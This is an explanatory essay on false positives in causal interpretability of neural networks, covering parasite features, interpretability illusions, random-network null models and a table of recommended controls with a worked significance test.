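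If the shifts of 1 to 9 count as controls for the shift of 10, the selectivity of the carry result is at most 3.4 points, so the result gives almost no evidence that the carry controls the tens digit. It shows that layer 20 has a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and other directions that move the answer up or down by a fixed amount.

In the last task, the adjectives in prompts like "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" determine whether "positive" or "negative" should follow. Sutter and colleagues trained the map to use the noun instead, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Swapping "breakfast" and "concert" sentences with the same adjectives should then change the sentiment. At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, the swap made the target word about 37 times more likely relative to the other one (a score of 3.6).

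The false match held on test sentences whose nouns and adjectives did not appear in training. In the Alpaca study, the alignment on random weights failed to transfer, which showed that it was spurious. But a trained model's separation between food and entertainment is general, and so is its steering direction for sentiment, so a map that joins them will generalise too. In the sentiment result, swaps between two nouns of the same category scored about 1.5 although the variable's value had not changed, which does look wrong for a real variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewarded the map for raising the shared label.

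### What the two dimensions contain

Because the extra linear step acts on only two coordinates, a researcher can plot the whole space the map uses. Sutter and colleagues laid a grid over this plane. For each grid point, they moved the hidden state of a random test prompt to that point and recorded how the output changed.

For both the gender task and the carry task, the unaltered prompts formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, inside a region where the output did not change. The output shifted at the ends of the other diagonal. A comparison map of the same kind was trained on subject-verb number agreement in Pythia-1B, where the subject's number does control the verb. It scored 4.3 at layer 2, the best layer. There, singular prompts lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs and plural prompts in the region for plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the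 prompts and steer the output.

Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the two diagonals are perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than the position of the prompts, because the linear step stretches the plane, and directions that are perpendicular there need not be perpendicular in the model. If the plane held the carry, moving a sum without a carry to the place where carrying sums sit would add 10 to the answer, but in the picture this move changes nothing. The answer changes only when the swap replaces one coordinate and leaves the other, which moves the state to a corner of the plane where no prompt in the task lies. Swapping both coordinates together should therefore remove the effect of a parasite feature and preserve that of a real one. This test takes little compute and needs no picture.

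They also deleted the plane by projecting it out of Llama's hidden state at layer 20. Accuracy on addition was then 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model. Deleting random planes gave an average of 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the plane that supposedly holds its carry.

The ablation supports the other evidence but would not be enough by itself. Language models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so accuracy might also hold up after deleting a variable the model uses. Accuracy after deletion was also about two and a half standard deviations below the random average, which may be a small but real loss. The most useful addition would be the same ablation on the number feature, which the model does use, but they do not report one. If deleting that feature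 also lowered accuracy by only a fraction of a point, the result for the carry would mean little. The gender task has nothing to ablate, because the model doesn't make verbs depend on gender.

### The earlier dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about false matches of this kind. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in the MLP layers of transformers. An MLP layer expands the hidden state, applies a non-linearity and compresses the result. In GPT-2 Small, it goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back, so the compression has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes have no effect on anything later in the model.

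An illusory direction is an equal mix of two others. One is disconnected: it lies in the null space, so it has no effect on the output, but its value differs between inputs. The other is dormant: it could change the output, but its value hardly varies between inputs. A swap along the mixture uses the difference between inputs along the disconnected direction to change the value along the dormant one, which can change the output.

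They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For input $x$ the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero. Replacing the hidden state's component along an equal mix of these two units for input 1 with the component for input 5 gives the state (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the third unit, which the network actually uses.

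Makelov and colleagues then tested a real case, GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two names is repeated, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's expanded state and another in the residual stream after layer 8. For each swap, they measured how often the answer flipped and by what percentage the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

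| What the swap replaced | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP changed the output far more than patching the entire MLP state, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output. In the residual stream, removing the part that the main reading heads ignore made little difference. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS finds both faithful and illusory directions, and recommended running it on the residual stream, which the output of every component at a token position has to pass through.

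In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They raised three main objections, some stronger than others.

Their most concrete objection concerns the size of the effect. They read an IIA of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and they pointed out that the preference measure can mislead, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the preference by about half but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that shifts half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

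A related objection concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction fits an uninteresting algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but Makelov and colleagues did test the indirect object directions on held-out examples with new names and templates.

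Wu and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the copying network, both sides accept that the third unit carries $x$. Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part of that unit's direction and repeated the swap from 5 into 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction kept only 20 per cent of its effect.

But this result depends on whether the shortened direction is rescaled to unit length before the swap. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in the toy network it removes the loss for the accepted direction. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the accepted direction keeps its full effect. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one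 direction is left in this small network once the null space is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the accepted one. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions remain.

They are still right on the broader point that there is no reason to expect a real representation to avoid the null space of the next layer, so some reliance on the null space isn't proof of error. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one. They concede, too, that the GPT-2 result could come from two real signals in the MLP that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, mainly because they found illusory directions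 with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned signals.

Parasite features don't depend on the null space. The model can use the discriminative direction for some other purpose, such as choosing pronouns, and the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasite features. The objections about weak effects and single training pairs don't apply to the carry result, which has an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent on held-out sums after training on tens of thousands of others. Sutter and colleagues made all their interventions in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommended, so working there does not prevent the problem.

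The swap does change Llama's answer, so the carry direction reflects something real about Llama. But the claim under test is that Llama uses the carry in this way when it adds, and the results for 1 to 9 show that the same evidence would support nine other claims that nobody believes.

### States that the network never visits

Another way to look for false matches is to check whether the network could produce the swapped hidden state by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that it often could not. If the natural states fill a disc, for example, taking the first coordinate from a point on its right edge and the second from a point on its top edge gives a point outside the disc. Swapping single coordinates between all pairs of natural states always gives another natural state only if those states fill a box aligned with the axes.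 The paper also found that, for all three common methods it tested, including Boundless DAS on a language model, altered states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other.

The paper divides these divergences into harmless and pernicious ones. A change is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network, for example because it lies in the null space. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs. In one worked example, adding the average difference between two classes flips the network's decision as intended, but for one input it does so through a unit that no natural input of either class activates. An extension of the same network shows a delayed effect. The altered state gives the expected answer in one context but, unlike a natural state, gives an unrelated third answer in another.

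A penalty can keep altered states closer to natural ones. For each swap, the researcher finds natural inputs with the variable values the altered state should have, averages their hidden states and penalises the distance to this average. In an experiment on Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, where the penalty replaced the usual loss, it reduced the distance between natural and altered states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps worked better on classes left out of training.

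This may not catch parasite features. In the invented example, the swap moves a masculine singular subject to the state (1.1, 2.4), which combines feminine gender with a plural verb. A model would probably reach a similar state without intervention on reading "The women". Sutter and colleagues make the more general point that the altered state may be one the model often reaches, but never from the inputs in question. A check against all of the model's states would miss this, so the check would have to use only states from the task's own prompts.

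Divergence can also occur when the variable is real. Swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 makes the ones digits add to 11 without a carry, which never happens in a natural sum. The penalty might still expose the gender algorithm. The natural states with a feminine singular subject all lead to "is", so the penalty would pull towards "is" while the training loss pulled towards "are". Sutter and colleagues did not try adding the penalty.

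### Why an untrained baseline can miss a parasite feature

A parasite feature needs both a direction that separates the inputs and a direction that steers the output. Untrained networks often have the first, because they keep different inputs distinct. Whether they have the second depends on the task. A random network can have directions that favour one of two words over the other, which is why DAS had some effect on Pythia before training. But only a network that has learned to produce sums could have a direction that adds 10 to the answer to any sum.

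An untrained copy of Llama would therefore probably score very low on the carry task, even though the match in the trained model is false. The large gap between the two scores would show only that training had created the steering direction, but a reader would take it as evidence for the algorithm. *Parasite Features* reports no run on an untrained network, so this remains a prediction.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues randomised only the MLP they were testing. The trained layers before it still supplied the signal about the names, and the trained layers after it could still turn that signal into an answer. The illusory direction became stronger. Randomising one component in a trained model can therefore reveal a false match that would not appear if the whole model were randomised.

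A shuffled-variable baseline has the opposite weakness. It keeps the trained model and its steering directions but assigns the variable's values at random among types of input. Unless there are few types compared with the width of the layer, no single direction is likely to separate these random groups cleanly, so the score will be low. A single direction does separate sums by their real carry, and the map can exploit that separation whether or not the model uses the carry for the tens digit.

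An unrelated-variable control keeps both directions intact but pairs a real property of the input with an output that the property does not govern, so only the link between them is false. The gender task and the carry shifts of 1 to 9 are controls of this kind. The carry shifts are better for testing a specific claim because they use the same model, layer, prompts and input property as the claim. But the high scores on these controls do not show that Llama lacks a carry variable, because, as Sutter and colleagues note, the model might store one in a non-linear form that their map cannot reach.

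## If a control scores as high as the trained network, is the claim refuted?

A tie does not refute the claim, but it removes the support that the trained network's score seemed to give. A high IIA is evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if networks that do not implement it would probably score lower. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a network implements the algorithm, and that networks that do implement it reach a high IIA 95 per cent of the time. If networks that do not implement it reach a high IIA only 10 per cent of the time, a high score raises the probability from 30 to 80 per cent. If they also reach it 95 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

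On the 410M Pythia model, the eight-layer RevNet scored as well before the model was trained as after, so its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This doesn't weaken the linear map's result, which appeared only with training and has to be judged by its own controls.

A tie can still leave a claim improbable. Many algorithms solve the same task, so the probability that the network uses any particular one starts out low. If the tied score was the only evidence for the claim, the claim is no more probable than it was before the experiment.

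### Where a high control score comes from

The alignment map may be doing the computation. If so, shrinking the map should lower the control score, as it did in the equality networks. The map should also fit a wrong algorithm about as well as the right one, as the RevNets did with And-Or and And-Or-And.

A map that computes the answer itself still needs information about the inputs and a way to change the output, and an untrained network may supply both. A researcher can remove the information while leaving the map as flexible as before, for example by replacing the input vectors with fresh noise on every run. If the score then falls to chance, the map depended on input information that the random layers passed on.

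Random weights may also already hold usable structure, which is how Geiger and colleagues explained the success of rotations on very wide random networks. If so, a weak map should be enough for a high score, and the score should rise with the width of the layer. The score should also vary between random draws of the weights, whereas a map that does the computing itself should do about equally well on every draw.

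An untrained network at chance on the task does not implement the whole algorithm, but one of its directions might happen to track whether two objects are equal. A high score for that network would then be partly correct, and training might have built on the same direction. A tie between the two networks would show that training did not create the variable, but not that the trained network doesn't use it.

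### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

The same question arose for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, often an image, that most affect a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomized. This is probably because a photograph of a bird already contains the bird's outline, so a method that mostly traces outlines will draw a convincing bird whatever the weights are. The trained network may well attend to the bird, but the plausible map is not evidence that it does.

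Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave a similar result on language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. To check this, they have a language model describe the text on which a feature is active, then test how well the description predicts where else the feature is active.

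Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In the largest model, automated descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. When they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the descriptions scored little better than chance.

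The noise condition helps separate the explanations because the SAE was as free to fit noise as text, but its features on noise could not be described. The high scores on random transformers must therefore depend on something in the text that random weights pass on, most simply the identity of each token. A second measure supports this. In the random models, a feature tended to be active on one token or a few, while in the trained model features were active on more tokens in later layers.

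But random layers may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to a small random network, its output was nearly as easy to rebuild from a few features as its output for structured input. They conclude that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of their input, amplify it or both, and leave open which matters more in transformers.

Earlier work had found clearer gaps. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores on random copies of their smaller models. They suggest that the chess result differs because of the data. In language, a specific concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, so the sparse structure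 of text corresponds to meaning, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If they are right, a control result on one task is weak evidence about another.

The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The tie between trained and random models discredits one score, but the count of tokens per feature did separate them.

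### When the trained network scores below its untrained copy

The two smallest Pythia models aligned better with the algorithm before training than after it, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one gives a negative number. That cannot mean training removed the algorithm, because the random network never had it.

Subtracting the untrained copy's score from the trained network's isolates the network's contribution only if the map contributes the same amount to both scores. The map's contribution depends on how easily it can read the inputs from the hidden states and how easily it can move the output, and training changes both. A positive difference may mean only that training made the output easier to steer. A network that does implement the algorithm could score below its untrained copy if training had crowded its hidden states into a few directions. And if the untrained copy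 scores 0.95, the difference can't exceed 0.05, whatever the trained network computes.

An "untrained" network can also be built in different ways. Heap and colleagues used each Pythia model's starting weights, and also copies with random weights matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights. On several measures, the matched copies were closer to the trained model than the starting weights were. The researchers suspect that the scale of the weights, which training changes, affects these measures. So when a trained network scores below its starting weights, scoring a matched copy and a few early checkpoints would show whether the difference in scale is responsible. Reporting all the scores is safer than reporting only the difference between two of them.

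### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

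The paper uses "dead salmon" for cases where a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null model, such as the same analysis run on the same architecture with random weights. Comparing a score with chance isn't enough, because a random network can also score far above chance.

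Its experiments show this with linear probes, each compared with the same probe on 100 random networks. On BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from its random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The paper's quantity of interest is the trained model's lead over the random copies, which is a difference between two scores, so the problem with the small Pythia models applies to it too.

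A third experiment shows how much a low control score depends on what the researcher randomises. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The paper randomised the transformer's layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and after the last random layer the figure was still 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better.

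If the embeddings had been random too, the control would probably have scored near zero, because a random vector for "Lisbon" contains no information about where Lisbon is. A researcher would then have attributed to the layers geographic information that was already in the embeddings. A low control score rules out only the errors that the control can reproduce, so an untrained Llama would also be a poor check on the false carry variable.

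On causal methods, the paper relies on other people's experiments. It cites the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described, an exhaustive study of small networks, and Sutter and colleagues, who it says proved that existing causal abstraction methods can explain random networks in general. This overstates the proof, which covers only unrestricted maps, whereas most existing studies use rotations. The proof also covers only networks that solve the task, and the evidence on random networks comes from experiments.

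### What a null model cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not expect random networks to solve the whole problem, and calls the correction of dead salmons a low bar. Its main concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. It describes an interpretability task by a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the network, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer $S_e(q)$ is from the network's own answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$. The error of an explanation $e$ is

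$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, IIA is $1 - L_\mu$. A perfect IIA means that the explanation has zero error, but other explanations may also have zero error.

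*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found such a case in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. It tried every subset of neurons as a possible location for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms reached perfect IIA, each in more than one location. The search trained no alignment map, so a flexible map cannot explain the perfect scores. Even if no random copy of the network had matched these scores, the researcher would still have had two algorithms and several locations to choose from.

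*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this partly to overdetermination, when a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce its behaviour. In its smallest example, a network copies a binary input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so three explanations reproduce the behaviour: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both together. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which the $B$-only explanation does not predict. The same test on $B$ rules out the $A$-only explanation.

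Setting $A$ to the value it takes on another input is an interchange intervention, so the paper considers IIA better than deletion tests at telling explanations apart. But in this example the useful intervention was obvious in advance. In a large network, researchers do not know which swaps would distinguish the candidate explanations, and the paper treats finding them as an open problem.

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A tie between the trained network and its control leaves the question open, as does a tie between two algorithms on the trained network.

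### Potts's answers to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, one of the researchers who developed DAS, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) to answer people who think that networks are too complex to understand, that analysis matters less than engineering, or that interpretability has produced no improvements. He published the post four months before *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and does not discuss random-network controls, but two of his arguments are relevant to them.

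He answers the charge that networks are beyond understanding by arguing that they should be easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that this is an advantage, since researchers can inspect everything, intervene anywhere and build null models. But full access did not settle the XOR case, where the researchers could test every group of neurons and both algorithms still passed.

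Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) with better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and says that causal abstraction has improved the steering of language models. These practical gains are a good answer to people who call the field useless, but they don't show that a particular explanation is true. For example, the parasite feature for gender steers the verb, although the model doesn't choose its verbs by gender. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model.

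In June 2026, Potts discussed random networks in his annotations to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a comic song he wrote about interpretability methods. He says that finding structure in randomness may be the most significant risk for advanced causal methods. He argues that as activation vectors grow, a powerful enough method is almost certain to find directions that correlate with almost any target. He says he and his colleagues have used random baselines since their earliest work on DAS, and he thinks the best protection is to test whether an alignment generalises to new cases. In his view, the structure in random networks does not generalise in any meaningful way.

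The evidence for this is mixed. The Alpaca study is consistent with it, and Sutter and colleagues found that their map for indirect object identification scored poorly when the training and test sentences shared no names. On the equality task, however, their RevNets did well on random networks even with swaps not seen in training. Whether an alignment generalises depends on how different the new cases are. Even on a trained network, generalising is not enough, as the false link between food and sentiment showed.

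Potts accepts that requiring generalisation has limits. If a researcher trains the map on every relevant example, no hard cases are left for testing it. He also thinks this requirement does not answer Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps.

In the dispute with Makelov and colleagues, he considers the structure that DAS found to be mathematically real, and asks whether it matters if no input could ever activate it. He compares the structure to a talent for opera that a person could show only under impossible cosmic circumstances. Such a structure seems irrelevant to the claim that a network implements an algorithm, because that claim is about how the network computes its answers to the inputs it receives, and a structure that none of those inputs can activate plays no part in that.

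## Which controls should be reported before claiming that a network implements an algorithm?

A high IIA can be misleading. The map may have computed the variable itself, memorised which inputs need which answer, or combined two directions that the network keeps separate. The network may also fit another algorithm equally well. No single control detects all of these errors, so the claim needs several. In the table, "published" means that researchers have run the control on alignment maps, and "inferred" means that the control is supported by reasoning or by results from other methods.

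| Control | How to build it | False success it detects | What it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Score the unaltered network on the test inputs | High IIA on a network that cannot do the task | Wrong algorithms on a network that can | Published |
| Same-value swaps | Score separately the swaps where base and source share the variable's value | Swaps that correct the network's own mistakes | Maps that leave right answers alone | Inferred |
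| Fresh random copies | Redraw all the weights several times and refit the map each time | A map that does the algorithm's work itself | Matches that need trained directions, such as parasite features | Published |
| Step-0 checkpoint | Refit the map on the weights from which training began | Lucky structure in those starting weights | The same as fresh copies, and it gives only one score | Published |
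| Layer-wise re-randomisation | Redraw one layer or component and keep the rest | A match that doesn't need what that layer learned | Errors that need the layer's trained weights | Published for one MLP in GPT-2 |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | Keep the embeddings and redraw everything above them | Credit to the layers for what the embeddings already hold | The same as fresh copies | Published for probes, inferred for maps |
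| Shuffled variable | Reassign the variable's values at random among input types | A map that memorises a value for each type | Real properties that the network does not use | Published for probes, inferred for maps |
| Unrelated variable | Pair a real input property with an output it does not govern | Parasite features | Weak evidence if the control uses a different property or layer from the claim | Published |
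| Rival algorithm | Fit a map for another algorithm that solves the task | A score that several algorithms can reach | Rivals that nobody thought of | Published |
| Held-out entities | Test on names, nouns or numbers absent from training | Memorised combinations | Parasite features, which generalise | Published |
| Ablation | Delete the block, and delete random blocks of the same size | A block that steers the output but that the network does not need | Variables for which the network has a backup | Published |

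How many of these rows a study should report depends on its claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. "Swapping this block changes the verb" is a causal claim, and success on held-out swaps is enough to support it. "The model chooses its verbs by this variable" is a mechanistic claim and requires most of the rows in the table.

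### Accuracy, and which inputs to keep

Papers should report the network's accuracy with every IIA, which makes a separate test of self-swaps unnecessary. They should separately score swaps between different inputs with the same value, because these show whether the map corrects the network's mistakes.

Researchers often keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, as Sutter and colleagues did when they trained their maps for *Parasite Features*. This makes sense for the trained network, because a wrong answer to 27 + 64 reveals little about how the network adds. But an untrained language model gets almost nothing right, so the same filter would leave almost no data for the control. Filtering once, by the trained network's answers, and using the same inputs for every copy of the network solves this. The share of inputs removed also needs reporting. For Llama's two-digit sums it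 is under 1 per cent, but if a model is right 60 per cent of the time, the result describes only that 60 per cent.

Filtering out a model's errors would remove the evidence for some claims. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, for example, studies why models choose the wrong pronoun, and two of its three candidate mechanisms explain errors.

### Choosing what to randomise

Freshly initialized copies of the network and its step-0 checkpoint have weights from the same distribution. Fresh copies are more useful because a significance test needs many scores and a single checkpoint gives only one. The step-0 checkpoint matters when the starting weights might by luck have contained a useful direction that training then kept.

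Keeping the trained embeddings in the untrained network matters when they may already encode the variable, as they partly did for the locations of places. The same is probably true of the gender of names, so a claim that a model's first ten layers compute it needs this control.

Randomising the whole network also destroys the learned directions that steer the output, so an untrained Llama would probably not reproduce the false carry. One compromise is to randomise only the layers before the swap and keep the later ones trained. The random layers still pass on enough information to identify the input, and the trained layers may still be able to move an answer by 10. If the map succeeds on this hybrid, its score did not depend on anything the early layers had learned. A low score is harder to interpret, because the later layers receive states unlike those in training. In the nearest published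 experiment, Makelov and colleagues randomised a single MLP, so these expectations about the hybrid are inferences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to the hidden states at the layer under study, which costs very little. For DAS this needs care. Let $Q$ be the random rotation and $R$ the rotation that DAS learns. If the researcher undoes $Q$ before the next layer, the swap becomes

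$$h^{*} = (RQ)^{-1}\big(P\,RQ\,h_s + (I-P)\,RQ\,h_b\big).$$

The product $RQ$ is itself a rotation, so the best possible score is the same with or without $Q$, and the control always matches the trained network's score. To avoid this, the researcher has to leave $Q$ in place so that the later layers receive scrambled states.

### How to shuffle a variable

Giving every input a random value, the obvious way to shuffle a variable, would make the control uninformative. Nothing in training could predict the values of the test inputs, so a rotation and a ten-layer RevNet would both score at chance.

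Hewitt and Liang avoided this in their control tasks by giving each word type one fixed random label. The same idea works for alignment maps, although this is an inference from probing. In two-digit addition, for example, the ones digits of the two numbers determine the carry, so the ordered pair of ones digits is a natural input type. Of the 100 such types, 45 produce a carry.

1. List the 100 types with their real carries.
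2. Deal the 45 carries out again at random among the 100 types, and keep this assignment for the whole experiment. The pair (7, 4) might lose its carry and the pair (1, 2) might gain one.
3. Label each swap by the new values. If base and source have the same value, the network's answer should stay as it is. If only the source has a carry, the answer should rise by 10, and if only the base has one, it should fall by 10.
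4. Train the map on sums that cover all 100 types, and test it on new sums, whose ones digits will all have occurred in training.
5. Repeat with several shuffles.

Apart from accidental overlap with the real carry, a map can now beat chance only by recognising the ones digits and memorising their assigned value. The score measures how well the map can do this, and selectivity is the score on the real carry minus this score. Chance is the same for both scores, because base and source share a value in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5 per cent of random pairs.

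The third step defines the target as a change to the network's answer. Running the whole addition algorithm with the shuffled carries instead would give wrong sums. If the shuffle assigns no carry to (7, 4), the algorithm's answer to 27 + 64 is 81 before any swap. The network answers 91, so a self-swap could never match the target, and the control would score low for a reason unrelated to the map. With the real carry, the two definitions give the same targets.

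The test types must also appear in training, because memorised values don't help with a new type. If only 90 per cent of test inputs had types seen in training, both inputs would have such types in 81 per cent of random pairs, and even a map that memorised perfectly would score only about 0.9. For the real variable, the researcher can instead train on 80 of the 100 types and test on the other 20. A map that has found the carry should still work on the new types.

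A shuffled-variable control also needs enough input types. If a binary variable is true for two of four types, there are only six ways to shuffle its values. One is the original assignment and another is its inverse, which produces the same targets in a task with two answers, so a third of the shuffles would be equivalent to the real variable. The sentence forms ABAB and ABBA give only two types, so a shuffle for indirect object identification needs finer ones, such as each combination of template and names.

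With only 100 types and 4,096 dimensions in Llama's hidden state, even a linear map may be able to memorise the types, so the control may score high. This would not be a fault in the control, because the same map could also have memorised the real carry.

### The same search for every control

A control is comparable only if it uses the same class of map, block size, training pairs and number of gradient steps, and the same procedure for tuning and choosing seeds. If the researcher tried four learning rates on the trained network and kept the best, each control needs the same search.

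Choosing a layer is a form of tuning. The study of pronoun fidelity trained maps at every second layer and kept the layer with the highest IIA on the evaluation set, separately for each mechanism and model. In a model with 32 layers, that means choosing the best of 16 scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true IIA is 0.60 at every layer and the researcher measures each one on 200 independent swaps. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.035, and the best of the 16 will average about 0.66. Scoring the chosen layer again on fresh swaps removes this upward bias. The researcher should still choose each control's best layer by the same rule, because an untrained network may be easiest to align at a different depth.

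*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that null models need not take much compute, and that several take one forward pass or less. This is true of building them, but DAS has to fit a new map to each one, so 20 networks with 16 layers and ten seeds require 3,200 fits. A researcher without enough compute for that can use fewer layers and seeds, provided she makes the same cuts for the trained network.

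Choosing the class of map is harder. Sutter and colleagues advise linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It helps to report IIA for several classes, from a rotation to the most flexible map, such as a RevNet, and to run the controls for each. If a rotation beats its controls, the researcher does not need the RevNet. If only the RevNet succeeds, its controls show whether that success is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

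### A worked significance test

Scores from many controls allow a simple test. The researcher fits the map to the trained network and to $B$ untrained copies, and counts the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at or above the trained score}}{B + 1}.$$

If training made no difference to the score, each of the $B + 1$ networks would be equally likely to score highest. With 19 copies, the trained network would score highest by chance one time in 20. The next table shows three invented claims, each with a trained IIA of 0.91.

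| Invented claim | IIA of the 19 untrained copies | Copies at or above 0.91 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| B | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| C | 0.84 to 0.94 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

With 19 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so even claim A can't get below 0.05. With 20 copies the smallest is 1/21, or about 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 copies.

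Claims A and B have the same p-value because the test uses only the ranking of the scores. In claim A the untrained copies score near chance, but in claim B the map reaches about 0.87 on random weights, and training adds very little. The untrained copies' scores therefore have to appear next to the p-value.

The gap in claim B may be due to chance. On 1,000 independent swaps, an IIA of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.009, so it is hard to distinguish from 0.90. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers typically report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a finite sample of swaps and often from a search with random elements. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the test data, gives a confidence interval and can reuse stored activations. Resampling sentences is safer than resampling swaps because one sentence may appear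 in many swaps.

If a researcher tests 16 layers separately at the 0.05 level, an untrained network will pass at an average of 0.8 layers. She can avoid this by taking each network's best score across layers and ranking the trained network's best score among those of the untrained networks, which gives one p-value for the whole search.

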